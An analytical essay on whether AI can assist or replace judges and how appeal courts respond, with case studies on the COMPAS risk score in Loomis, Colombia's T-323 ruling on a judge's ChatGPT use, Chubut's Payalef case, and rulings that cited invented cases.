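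### The case for an AI judge

If accuracy in the first courtroom matters so much, perhaps an accurate enough AI should decide cases itself. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that people should assess an AI judge by its rulings and ignore how it produces them. He proposed a test in which a program and a group of average human judges would decide the same cases, and a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who had written which. The program would be good enough if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the human ones. For findings of fact, he suggested a separate test using recorded testimony where the organisers know the truth.

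Volokh compares the step from assistant to judge to a promotion. A law firm checks a junior lawyer's drafts until it trusts the lawyer's judgment. He asks why judges should keep editing a program's drafts if they almost never had to revise them. He expects a program to be cheaper and faster, and free of human prejudices such as favouring a friend or a campaign donor. It might pick up other prejudices from its training data, but he thinks designers could test for them. He also expects it to exercise discretion more consistently than human judges, which would help people predict what the law requires of them.

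These are serious advantages. Human judges get tired, and they disagree about similar cases. Appeals correct some of the results, but slowly, and many losing parties can't afford to appeal. AI could also change Shavell's comparison between trials and appeals. He assumed that greater accuracy at trial would be expensive because the legal system would have to pay for it in every case. If software can cheaply check every citation in every draft, preventing citation errors may cost less than correcting them on appeal.

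Volokh's argument against appeals is weaker. He suggests in a footnote that AI judges might make appeals unnecessary, since there is little point in having a decision "reviewed by much the same AI program". This is the extreme case of the correlated-error problem, since a second court whose errors were perfectly correlated with the first's would catch nothing the first one missed. But that is an equally good reason to give the appeal to someone else. Volokh allows that appeals might keep some value if one program applied the law better and another developed it better. For jury-like decisions he proposes a vote among several separately built programs, but the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that such a panel would be less independent than it looked.

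The comparison with promotion does not support abolishing appeals either. When a magistrate judge becomes a district judge, parties can still appeal the new judge's rulings. Promotion also depends on the average quality of a judge's work, which does not show whether the particular ruling under appeal is correct. Volokh's example of a test uses ten tasks, and a program that goes badly wrong in one case out of a hundred has about a 90% chance of completing ten without such an error. A longer test would help, but people whose cases the program still got wrong would need some way to complain.

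Another problem with using persuasion as the standard is that an opinion that leaves out a witness's testimony can persuade anyone who has not read the transcript. Volokh relies on experienced evaluators to resist rhetorical tricks, and they may well do so, but however experienced they are, they cannot learn an omitted fact from the opinion itself. The losing party, who sat through the trial, might notice the omission immediately.

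Volokh wrote before chatbots and could treat the idea as a thought experiment. Researchers have since tested language models as judges, and the arguments on both sides are now less hypothetical. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who hold that judges should follow the meaning of the enacted words, ought to welcome machine judges. He imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run model called Judge.AI applies them. People could also ask the model for an opinion before they acted. Such a system might be very predictable, but if the model misread a statute, everyone who asked would receive the same misreading and plan around it. The country would need another body with the power to rule that the model was wrong.

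In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) rejects AI judges even if they can accurately predict what a good human judge would decide, because the predictions would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh would answer that only the result matters. That answer is somewhat persuasive for a party who wants the right outcome, but less so where a ruling is supposed to give reasons that people can argue with, because the written reasons may have no connection to how the program reached its result. Volokh accepts this and replies that human judges often can't say why they believed a witness either.

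Lat takes a more cautious position in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, reporting that Chief Justice John Roberts was "sure" in 2023 that judges were not about to become obsolete. The "yet" in the title matters because an objection based on AI's current errors weakens as the models improve.

### What remains if the AI is rarely wrong

Suppose AI assistance reduces the wrong rulings in the invented court from 200 a year to 20. If people appeal at the same rates as before, they would bring three appeals against wrong rulings and 99 against correct ones. Appeals judges would see about 33 meritless appeals for every good one. They would have good reason to presume the appellant wrong, and they might stop looking carefully. Schwartz had the opposite worry, that rational judges would presume the appellant right. Correcting errors would, on its own, be a weak reason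 to keep a full appeal in every case.

Even if AI-assisted rulings had a low error rate, courts would still have a reason to keep some human review, because otherwise nobody could be sure the rate stayed low as laws changed, new kinds of dispute appeared, and companies updated their models. Appeals provide some evidence about errors, but only from cases where somebody complained, so a legal system that relied heavily on AI should probably also have judges re-examine a random sample of rulings.

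Some legal questions have no single correct answer against which to measure an AI's accuracy. A statute may require a "reasonable" rent or a custody arrangement in the child's best interests, and two well-informed judges can disagree without either having made a mistake. Linna and Linna doubt that existing techniques can resolve such open-ended language, because it calls for discretion. Even if a model could imitate that discretion perfectly, someone would have to decide whose discretion it should imitate. Volokh would address this problem by letting a human council review the most value-laden cases, such as those on abortion or guns. He says these make up a small portion of appellate judges' work, but family and sentencing judges make value judgments every week.

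That argument supports having a human judge, but not obviously a second one. The same is true of the simplest argument from accountability, which is that a judge takes an oath, signs the ruling and can lose the job, none of which means much for software. A second court helps when the first judge has relied too heavily on a tool, because someone with no interest in defending the ruling must then decide whether to endorse it under their own name. The need for public reasons supports a second court more directly. Judges write for readers who might reject their reasons, and only a higher court can both reject those reasons and change the outcome.

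Setting precedent, rulings that later courts must follow, also requires some hierarchy of courts. If two trial courts interpret a law differently, a higher court has to choose, however carefully each court reasoned. Private appeals aren't an ideal way to bring it such questions. As Shavell notes, a reversal that makes new law may be worth far more to society than to the person who pays for the appeal, so people may settle or give up in cases that would have clarified the law for everyone. But if a higher court picked its own questions instead, the losing party would have no say.

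Perhaps the most durable argument concerns minorities. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) starts from a footnote in the US Supreme Court's 1938 *Carolene Products* decision. The Court said that judges should generally defer to legislatures on economic matters but look more closely at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", whom ordinary politics may fail to protect. The legal scholar John Hart Ely later developed this idea into a theory of constitutional review. He argued that courts should step in when those in power block the channels of political change, or when a majority keeps disregarding a minority's interests out of prejudice, even though the minority can vote.

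Katyal argues that AI systems reproduce the second problem. A system that learns from past decisions treats them as a guide to future ones, so a group that was missing from the data, or that earlier officials treated badly, may continue to lose. She proposes separating the AI system that makes the decision from the body that reviews it, as constitutions separate legislatures from courts. Where lawsuits are too difficult, she proposes independent bodies with court-like powers.

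Her main example is a case about Houston teachers whose school district rated them with a secret algorithm owned by the company SAS. Twelve lost their jobs with little explanation. Experts who saw the source code concluded that the teachers could not meaningfully verify their scores. A federal court found the secrecy incompatible with due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, and the case settled a few months later. The teachers didn't have to prove that any score was wrong, so their argument would have worked against an accurate algorithm too.

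Low error rates can also hide the harm that worries Katyal. If an AI gets 20 rulings wrong out of 2,000, its error rate is 1%. If all 20 concern one group of 50 people, the rate for that group is 40%. And if the developers measured accuracy by comparing the AI with past human rulings, an AI that repeated a long-standing bias in those rulings would be counted as accurate. Katyal's argument therefore weakens less than most as AI improves.

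The argument has limits. Critics of Ely have long complained that he cared too much about fair procedure and too little about the substance of rights, as Katyal acknowledges. Precedent also carries the past forward, as a model does, although a court can openly overrule a case and a model's output does not show which old pattern it follows. One of Katyal's examples of separation, the data protection assessments required by the GDPR, is weak because the organisation that decides to use the data also carries out the assessment. An appeals court is much more independent, unless it consults the same model as the lower court.

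### Cases of major public interest

These arguments give some support to the claim that human review remains necessary in cases of major public interest. Such cases often depend on value judgments, they create precedents, and they may decide how a majority treats a minority. They would need human review even if the AI never misread a statute or invented a case. A mistake in such a case also affects many more people than a mistake in an ordinary dispute.

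But the claim is misleading if it implies that ordinary cases need review less. Suppose that one case determines the rights of 10,000 tenants, that another 10,000 tenants each have their own eviction case, and that courts get 5% of each kind of case wrong. The expected number of people harmed by an error is then 500 in the big case and 500 across the small ones. Suppose also that the losing side would appeal a wrong ruling 90% of the time in the big case and 5% of the time in the small ones, and that the appeals court catches 80% of the errors in both. After appeals, the expected number falls to 140 in the big case but only to 480 in the small ones. These figures are again invented, but the gap comes entirely from the difference in appeal rates.

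A difference in that direction is likely. Companies, governments and campaign groups can pay for appeals in important cases, and their lawyers will look up every citation. A tenant who owes $3,000 may know the ruling is wrong and still be right not to appeal. At the 60% chance of reversal used for a wrong ruling in the first example, the appeal would be worth $1,800 and cost $10,000. Someone in jail before trial has far more at stake, but the trial or a guilty plea may come before the appeal succeeds.

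AI will probably make this mismatch worse. Linna and Linna recommend that courts use AI in simple cases first and complex ones later. This is a sensible way to limit technical risk, but many simple cases are disputes over small debts and other routine matters, where the parties have the least money for an appeal. The courts that used AI most would then have the fewest rulings reviewed.

One response is to treat the tool itself as the matter of public interest. A decision to use the same drafting software for all eviction orders affects the rights of thousands of people, even though no single order does. The Houston teachers challenged a whole rating system in one case, and tenants or defendants could do something similar if they learned which tool the court used. But a ruling on the tool would not automatically reopen old orders, so people subject to wrong orders might still have to challenge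 them individually.

Another response is to make review cheaper. Shavell (2010) proposes letting losing parties choose between a full appeal and a short preliminary review, in which the higher court decides whether the case deserves a full appeal. In his illustration, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a short review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. Going straight to a full appeal is worthwhile only if it has at least a 40% chance of success. Starting with a short review would be worthwhile from about 23% if, as he assumes, the review reliably separates strong appeals from weak ones. He expects that many people who can't afford an appeal today would use the short review.

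A reviewer could catch an invented case quickly by looking it up, but would need longer to notice that a piece of testimony was missing. A busy appeals court would be tempted to have a language model do the first check. That would keep costs down, but the model could miss the same errors as the trial judge's model if the two were similar.

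## Constitutional rulings on courts that used AI

A higher court can correct a judge's overreliance on AI only if it can detect it. In Wisconsin, Colombia and the Argentine province of Chubut, higher courts have examined rulings whose text showed that the judge had used a risk score or a chatbot. All the rulings survived the constitutional challenge, and in each case the highest court involved accepted rather thin evidence that the judge had made the decision himself.

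### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and they charged him with five offences. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

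The presentence report included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a risk tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score, from one to ten, the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

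Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score violated due process in three ways. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis mainly argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check his score because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court held that a judge had violated due process by basing a death sentence partly on information the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions and answers, such as his 12 previous arrests. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

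That protects a defendant against incorrect inputs, but not against a formula that weights correct inputs badly. If the formula gave those 12 arrests twice the weight the evidence justified, Loomis could confirm the number of arrests but would have no way to find the mistake.

He also argued that COMPAS denied him an individualised sentence because it compares a defendant with a group. The justices partly agreed. They wrote that a sentence based on the score alone would raise due process problems, but that a score considered alongside other facts gives the judge more information. They noted that the state's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases. According to the department, a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has previously failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have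 never committed a violent offence.

Loomis's last argument concerned gender. Because the formula was secret, the parties could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought being male might raise his score directly, while the state said the tool only compared men with other men. The justices held that accounting for gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have been stronger. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court had refused to let Oklahoma set different drinking ages for men and women based on group statistics.

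The justices upheld the sentence largely because the trial judge said, after Loomis challenged it, that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. They concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record and his lawyer conceded that the sentence would have been unobjectionable without the score. But a judge defending his own sentence has an obvious reason to say this, and he may misremember how much several high scores influenced him.

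### What the Wisconsin warnings can do

The justices allowed COMPAS at sentencing within limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the determining factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Finally, a presentence report that contains COMPAS scores must set out these limits and warn the judge in writing that:

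- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to keep the weights and the scoring method secret.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
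- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The justices expected the state to update this list as new research appeared.

Critics doubted that warnings were enough. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process. An unsigned 2017 note in the Harvard Law Review objected that the warnings do not convey how serious the criticisms are, and that judges lack the training to evaluate a risk tool and face pressure to use one.

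The warnings also don't explain how a judge should use the score. A judge who reads that some studies raised questions about racial disparities still doesn't know how far to discount a score of eight for a Black defendant. The required warnings include no figures, although a footnote in the justices' opinion mentions studies that put the predictive validity of COMPAS between 0.50 and 0.73. If these are AUC values, the bottom of that range is no better than chance.

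Judges may not use the score to decide who goes to prison, but the justices expressly allowed them to use it to divert low-risk offenders who were headed there. These two rules are hard to reconcile. Suppose two men with similar records are both headed for prison, and a judge diverts only the one with the low score. The other man goes to prison because of his high score, even if the judge describes the decision as one about diversion.

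Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who gives a score any weight relies on it to that extent. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case, which would at least give an appeals court something to review. She also disclosed that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The majority had refused a brief from Northpointe, even though, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get."

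The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts. Judges in other states have mostly dealt with narrower questions. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a trial court violated due process by refusing to let a defendant see his complete risk assessment. That is consistent with *Loomis*, which depended on the defendant having seen the answers behind his score. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court did not decide a due process challenge to a risk tool because the defendant had forfeited it by not raising it at sentencing. Neither court decided whether a judge may use a score whose weights nobody in the courtroom knows.

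### ChatGPT in a child's health claim

Colombians can go to court over their constitutional rights much more quickly than Americans. Anyone who believes that a public authority, or a private company providing a public service, is violating their fundamental rights can bring a claim called a tutela. The procedure is informal, and the judge must rule within ten days. The losing side can appeal, and every tutela file then goes to the Constitutional Court, which selects some of them for review.

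In 2022 a mother brought a tutela against the health insurer of her autistic son. The published judgment calls them Blanca and Emilio to protect their privacy. Blanca was a single parent without steady work, and an official register listed her as living in extreme poverty. She wanted the insurer to stop charging fees for Emilio's care, pay for his transport to therapy and guarantee comprehensive treatment. A municipal judge granted the first two requests in December. The insurer appealed, arguing that autism is not in itself a mental disability that exempts a patient from fees.

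The appeal judge upheld the order on 30 January 2023. He reasoned that charging the fees would keep Emilio from getting care and that the insurer had not shown that Blanca could afford them. He then said he would use AI to "extend the arguments" and copied into the ruling four questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5, with the answers. He asked whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases, whether the fees were a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases.

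ChatGPT answered yes to all four questions, with qualifications to some. It attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, which is a national development plan, but the Constitutional Court later relied on two other laws and a decree. ChatGPT also told the judge that the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases in favour of patients, but named none.

According to La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico*, the judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, told a radio station that AI tools could make drafting easier without replacing judges. The Constitutional Court initially passed over the case and took it up only after two of its justices and the national ombudsman's office pressed for a review. The justices questioned Padilla and gathered evidence from universities, government bodies and OpenAI, and the reporting justice's office tried out ChatGPT.

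### Whether ChatGPT replaced the judge

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional de Colombia tested Padilla's ruling against the right to a "natural judge", the part of due process that guarantees everyone an independent and impartial judge designated in advance by law. The court concluded that the judge must also be human. It pointed out that the constitution requires members of the highest courts to be, among other things, lawyers and Colombian citizens by birth. This is weak textual support, because the drafters of the 1991 constitution were not choosing between human and machine judges. But the court had good reason to say that no existing Colombian law gives a machine the power to judge.

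A ruling that an AI makes without a judge's own evaluation is therefore invalid, however simple the case. The justices also held that a judge violates the right by using AI to replace the human reasoning needed to interpret facts and evidence, give reasons or reach a decision. Judges may use AI to manage files, find case law, or correct and summarise long texts, as long as someone in the court checks the result.

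The justices decided that ChatGPT had not replaced Padilla's reasoning because he had consulted it after making up his mind. They relied on the order of his ruling, in which he stated his position, identified the constitutional rules and a relevant precedent, applied them to Emilio's case, and only then turned to ChatGPT. He also testified that he had made the decision himself beforehand. The justices therefore found no violation of due process.

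The order in which a judge presents an argument is weak evidence of the order in which he thought of it. A judge who let a chatbot decide could easily hide it by writing up the reasons first and putting the transcript at the end. In Padilla's case, other facts supported his account. The municipal judge had already reached the same result without ChatGPT, and Padilla published the whole exchange when he could have left it out.

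The Constitutional Court's review left Emilio better off, for reasons unrelated to AI. Both lower courts had ordered transport only for therapy, and the Constitutional Court extended this to all his medical appointments related to autism. The insurer had agreed to waive the fees but had not told the clinics, so the justices ordered it to ensure the clinics stopped charging him.

### What Colombian judges must now disclose

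In September 2024 Colombia's judicial administration, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), issued a circular with a plain-language summary of the judgment attached. The Consejo explains that Padilla's ruling was valid but that he fell short on two duties. He was not fully transparent, despite printing every question and answer, and he risked misleading readers by including information that was not entirely accurate. He did protect the family's privacy, because he entered no personal data.

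Full transparency requires a judge to tell the parties that the court used AI, explain how the tool works and its limitations, and show where its output appears in the ruling. The judge must also explain why the tool was necessary and why he or she is competent to use it. Judges have separate duties to verify the information and protect personal data.

Judges using a general chatbot that is not specialised in Colombian law may ask it only descriptive questions, not how to resolve a case. Padilla's question about whether judges should grant such tutelas would clearly break this rule. His question about earlier Constitutional Court rulings probably would not, although a reliable answer would have nearly decided the case. The justices were also concerned that checking a chatbot's answers could take longer than working without one, and they encouraged the judiciary to develop its own specialised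 tool.

These duties could discourage judges from disclosing AI use. A judge with ten days to decide a tutela might have to write almost as much about the chatbot as about the claim, while one who does not disclose using it will usually avoid questions. T-323 also set no clear penalty for nondisclosure. The summary states that a judge who conceals AI use breaches a legal duty, but not that the ruling would automatically be invalid.

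The Constitutional Court gave the council four months to issue guidelines and told all court staff to follow 12 principles in the meantime, including human control and verification of sources. In December 2024 the council adopted Accord PCSJA24-12243, which permits AI as an aid to court work and leaves judges responsible for their decisions.

A speaker at a panel on the judgment, recorded in Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Relatoria Analisis de la sentencia T 323 Corte Constitucional* (2025), said that even without AI a judge can sign a text he has never seen, and that this is no better than taking the text from ChatGPT.

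### A leftover sentence in a robbery conviction

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in Chubut, convicted Raúl Payalef of breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The prosecution relied heavily on footage from neighbours' security cameras. A police officer who studied it said he recognised Payalef, and a forensic expert found that the man and the car in the footage closely resembled Payalef and his Renault Clio. Defence witnesses said Payalef had been working in another town.

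Payalef's lawyer asked the judge to exclude both pieces of evidence. He said the defence had been unable to check any formal record of how the police had extracted the footage, and that the expert's report was dated after the day the examination was supposed to take place. The judge rejected both objections in section IV of his written ruling. A Spanish sentence just above that section's heading translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

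The appeal judges came across the sentence while checking how the trial judge had answered the defence's objections. The appeal had not relied on it. Judge Carina Estefanía wrote that without the sentence they would never have discovered that the trial judge had used AI.

On 15 October 2025 the appeal judges unanimously annulled the conviction on their own motion. Their judgment, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), applied Accord 5435/2025, the provincial high court's rules for generative AI. Under the Accord, court staff may use AI for tasks such as drafting and summarising, but a trained person must review every output, staff must protect personal data, and judges may not delegate decisions to a machine. The appeal judges thought the leftover sentence showed poor supervision or none, and they noted that section IV still contained people's names.

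The three judges wrote separate opinions. Estefanía thought the trial judge had probably delegated the decision, which would violate the right to a natural judge. She also found it odd that, at the end of section IV, he seemed to have weighed the evidence before ruling on its validity.

Judge Martín Zacchino did not think the sentence was enough on its own, because the Accord permits AI. He was concerned that nobody could tell whether the judge had asked a chatbot to tidy up his writing or to solve the legal problem. Removing the citations had also made it impossible to check where the reasoning came from.

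Judge Hernán Dal Verme argued that reasons of unknown origin amount to bare assertions. Payalef could not properly contest them, and he had a constitutional right to have a higher court review his conviction. Dal Verme said Payalef might want to know, for example, whether the chatbot had information about his previous convictions, which could have biased its answer on whether the evidence was valid.

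The appeal judges ordered a new trial before a different judge and barred a harsher sentence. They did not rule on the disputed evidence themselves, because if they had made the first valid ruling, Payalef would not have had the usual review of it. They also sent the file to the provincial high court, which supervises judges, so that it could investigate how the trial judge had used AI.

Zacchino mentioned the most serious error only in a footnote. Section IV described the video evidence as "presented and reproduced" at the trial, but the prosecution never played the footage there. Either the chatbot or the judge could have made that mistake. A reader who knew nothing about AI could catch it by comparing the ruling with the trial record.

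### The high court's reversal

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, restored the conviction in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Under Chubut's code of criminal procedure, a court may annul a ruling only if an irregularity affected a constitutional guarantee or harmed a party. The high court held that uncertainty about how a judge wrote a ruling does not meet that standard. The appeal judges had in effect applied automatic reversal, while the high court required something closer to the test for harmless error.

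The high court judges also held that an appeal concerns the reasons a judge gives in the ruling, not the private deliberation behind them. They wrote that deliberation is secret under the code and that a judge does not have to account for the materials he used or rejected, but must give logical reasons that others can verify. In their view, the appeal judges should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who signed them, and then examined whether those reasons were sound.

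In *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, Losano (2026) asks whether the judge who signs an AI-written judgment or the program's developer should answer for errors in it. The Chubut high court made clear that the judge is responsible for everything in the ruling.

The Accord remains binding on judges, but the high court held that breaking it does not by itself void a ruling. It sent the case back for different appeal court judges to decide the defence's original objections. It did not say whether the trial judge had broken the rules or should face discipline. The high court's broad language about secrecy could complicate the inquiry, because the trial judge might argue that investigators have no right to see his prompts.

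### Reviewing the reasons or the process

The high court had a good argument about the remedy. Section IV did contain reasons. The trial judge wrote that the defence had not explained how the missing records or the later date had harmed its case, and an appeal court could assess that argument whoever had drafted it. The word "re-edited" may also mean that the chatbot had only reworked the judge's own text. A new trial would have put the victims and witnesses through the proceedings again because of an unconfirmed suspicion. Payalef's lawyer had asked for an acquittal, not a second trial.

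The judge had also announced his verdict in court before issuing the written ruling, and he said then that he had dealt with both objections. That suggests he decided the case himself. But Dal Verme checked the record of that hearing and found no explanation of why the judge had rejected the objections. The judge may therefore have made the decision while a chatbot supplied the reasons.

Under T-323, that would still be a violation, because Colombian judges may not let AI replace their reasoning when they justify a decision. Padilla passed this test partly because his own reasons came before the ChatGPT transcript. The trial judge in Esquel would have failed it if he had no reasons of his own on the two objections, but under the high court's approach, nobody on appeal may ask whether he had any.

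This makes the ban on delegation very hard to enforce through appeals. The high court said human control must be real, critical and prior to the ruling. But it attributed the text to the trial judge because he had signed it, even though he had apparently not read the line directly above one of his own headings. If a signature is always enough, a judge could delegate the whole decision without risking annulment, as long as the reasons were adequate.

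Appeal courts can still catch some of the rulings that judges delegate to AI if they check the text against the cited sources and the trial record. Payalef's lawyer complained at the appeal hearing that the prosecution had never shown the footage, so the new appeal judges could examine the false statement in section IV without asking who wrote it.

These methods detect delegation only when it leads to an error. If a judge asks a chatbot for a draft without citations, as the trial judge in Esquel may have done, appeal judges lose one of the easiest ways to check it. If the draft is also accurate and well argued, nothing in the text will distinguish it from the judge's own work. That may not matter to someone who, like Volokh, cares only about correct outcomes. But the Colombian justices held that people have a right to a human judge even in simple cases, so they would consider a machine's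 decision invalid even if it were correct.

The appeal judges' approach has a different weakness. They discovered the AI use only because the trial judge had carelessly left a sentence behind. If courts annulled rulings for undisclosed AI use, some judges would disclose it, but others would proofread more carefully to hide it. The high court's approach gives judges even less reason to disclose, because a ruling is unlikely to be annulled if the judge says nothing, and disclosure gives the losing party something to challenge.

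### What process review would do to judicial independence

Judges in Argentina and elsewhere have long kept their deliberations private. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said that courts should not question an official about how he had reached a decision, and it compared this to questioning a judge. If losing parties could demand a judge's notes, many would do so to look for an embarrassing remark. Judges might then avoid testing unpopular ideas, especially in cases against the government. A judge's prompts could reveal just as much as handwritten notes, including arguments the judge tried and rejected.

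*Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System* (Herrera, 2024) identifies a chatbot's possible effect on judicial independence and impartiality as one of the main questions in T-323. The Colombian justices wrote that no outside power, including AI, should influence how a judge considers a case. Dal Verme made a similar point about technology that private companies develop and judges use out of the parties' sight. If a chatbot's training has given it a bias and the judge keeps its use secret, the parties cannot challenge that bias. Secrecy can therefore hide a judge's reliance on a company's product, even if it also protects the judge's independence from the parties.

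A clerk can also influence a judge, and appeal courts don't normally ask to see a clerk's memos. But a clerk works under the judge's supervision and owes duties to the court. A clerk also works for one judge or court, while thousands of judges might use the same chatbot.

Courts could learn more about AI use without opening all deliberation to the parties. A judge could state in the ruling which tool they used and for which sections. This is less than T-323 requires but would have answered some of Zacchino's questions. The prompts could stay confidential by default. If the text contained an objective warning sign, such as a chatbot phrase, an invented case or a false account of the trial, the judge would have to explain the passage. If the explanation was inadequate, a judge from another court could inspect the prompts privately and report only whether the first judge had delegated the decision.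 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already allows a similar private inspection of trade secrets behind credit scores.

Under that procedure, the trial judge in Esquel would have been questioned about the leftover sentence before anyone considered a new trial. He might have shown that he wrote section IV himself and asked a chatbot only to improve the style. If he had instead asked it how to answer the defence, the appeal judges would have had the evidence of delegation that the high court found lacking. But the procedure would work only if the judge had kept the prompts, and it would not detect an AI-written ruling that contained no warning sign.

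## Appeals against rulings that cite invented cases

Anyone with a legal database can show that a case cited in a ruling does not exist, though appeal judges may never be able to prove that a chatbot wrote part of the ruling. Since mid-2025, higher courts in California, Georgia and India have found fabricated authority in at least six rulings. All of them condemned it, but their remedies differed widely. Some left the ruling in place, while India's Supreme Court cancelled one without asking whether the fabrication had made any difference.

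### An objection that came too late

The California Court of Appeal gave the mildest response in *Campos and Munoz*, a dog custody case it decided in March 2026. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the opinion in full. Joan Pablo Torres Campos had asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of the dog, Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free.

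Munoz's written statement cited *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 California Supreme Court decision about the emotional well-being of the people in a custody dispute. The case does not exist, and the volume and page given for it lead to a criminal appeal. Munoz had read about it in a blogger's article on Reddit. A letter from Bonar to Torres's lawyer also cited *Marriage of Teegarden*, a real case name with the wrong year, citation and holding. The real *Teegarden* concerned support payments to a disabled husband.

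The commissioner hearing the case ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to write up the order. She included both cases without looking them up. She did not report that they were invented until months into the appeal, in a second attempt to revive it after missing a deadline. Bonar called the accusation baseless and supplied more citations for *Twigg* and an exact decision date, all of them false. Bonar later conceded that she might have got some of this from AI tools.

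The appeals judges readily found an error. Pet custody is a matter of discretion, and they held that a court abuses its discretion if it relies in material part on fictional cases. The commissioner could have considered the parties' stability without the supposed precedents, but they may have given it more weight. The judges nevertheless upheld the order because Torres had forfeited the objection. His own lawyer had drafted the order and had every opportunity to check it. The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture, but they thought that would excuse the lawyer's failure to verify what she submitted. They fined Bonar $5,000.

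The result is awkward because Munoz's side introduced the invented cases and Munoz kept her win. But without forfeiture, a losing lawyer asked to draft the court's order could plant an invented case in it to create grounds for appeal. The judges also called the circumstances highly unusual, so the ruling may not hurt a party who merely failed to catch an opponent's invented case. It should not affect someone who first sees the invented case in the judge's own ruling, because they had no earlier chance to object.

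### Sound law with invented support

In August 2025, a trial judge in Andhra Pradesh, India, introduced invented cases herself when she cited four nonexistent judgments in a property dispute. She cited them in refusing the defendants' request to reject a report by an advocate commissioner, a lawyer the court had appointed to record the physical features of the land. The defendants said the commissioner had ignored instructions, failed to get a surveyor's help and colluded with the plaintiffs.

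The defendants noticed and went to the state's High Court, which asked the judge for an explanation. TaxGuru's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Alone Do Not Vitiate Judicial Orders* (2026) reports her reply that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the citations were genuine. She could not later find them in any official database.

The High Court upheld her order in January 2026. LiveLaw's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Citations Doesn't Vitiate Order If Correct Law Applied* (2026) quotes the test Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari applied. A higher court should interfere if the principle in the order is not the law, or if the invented rulings led the judge to misapply it. Tilhari found neither. He saw no harm to the defendants at that stage, because the judge had treated the commissioner's report as one piece of evidence, which they could still challenge by cross-examination at trial.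 Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound* adds that he regarded the principles she applied as settled law.

This is harmless-error review, and on these facts it is hard to fault on legal accuracy. The defendants could regain at trial anything they had lost, and they had not mainly disputed the merits of the order. But only the second court gave them a properly supported answer to their objection, so they had one fewer level of review than the law normally gives.

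Georgia's Court of Appeals also answered the legal question itself in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, decided on 10 June 2026, but there the trial order was wrong. Three Black former principals had sued a school district for race discrimination, and their lawyer drafted the order that let the claims proceed. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman) quotes the appeals judges, who found that the order ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination and relied on at least one invented case. They found it "regrettable" that the trial court had caught none of this. They overturned the order and held that the district was immune from some of the claims, as Elletson (2026) reported in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*.

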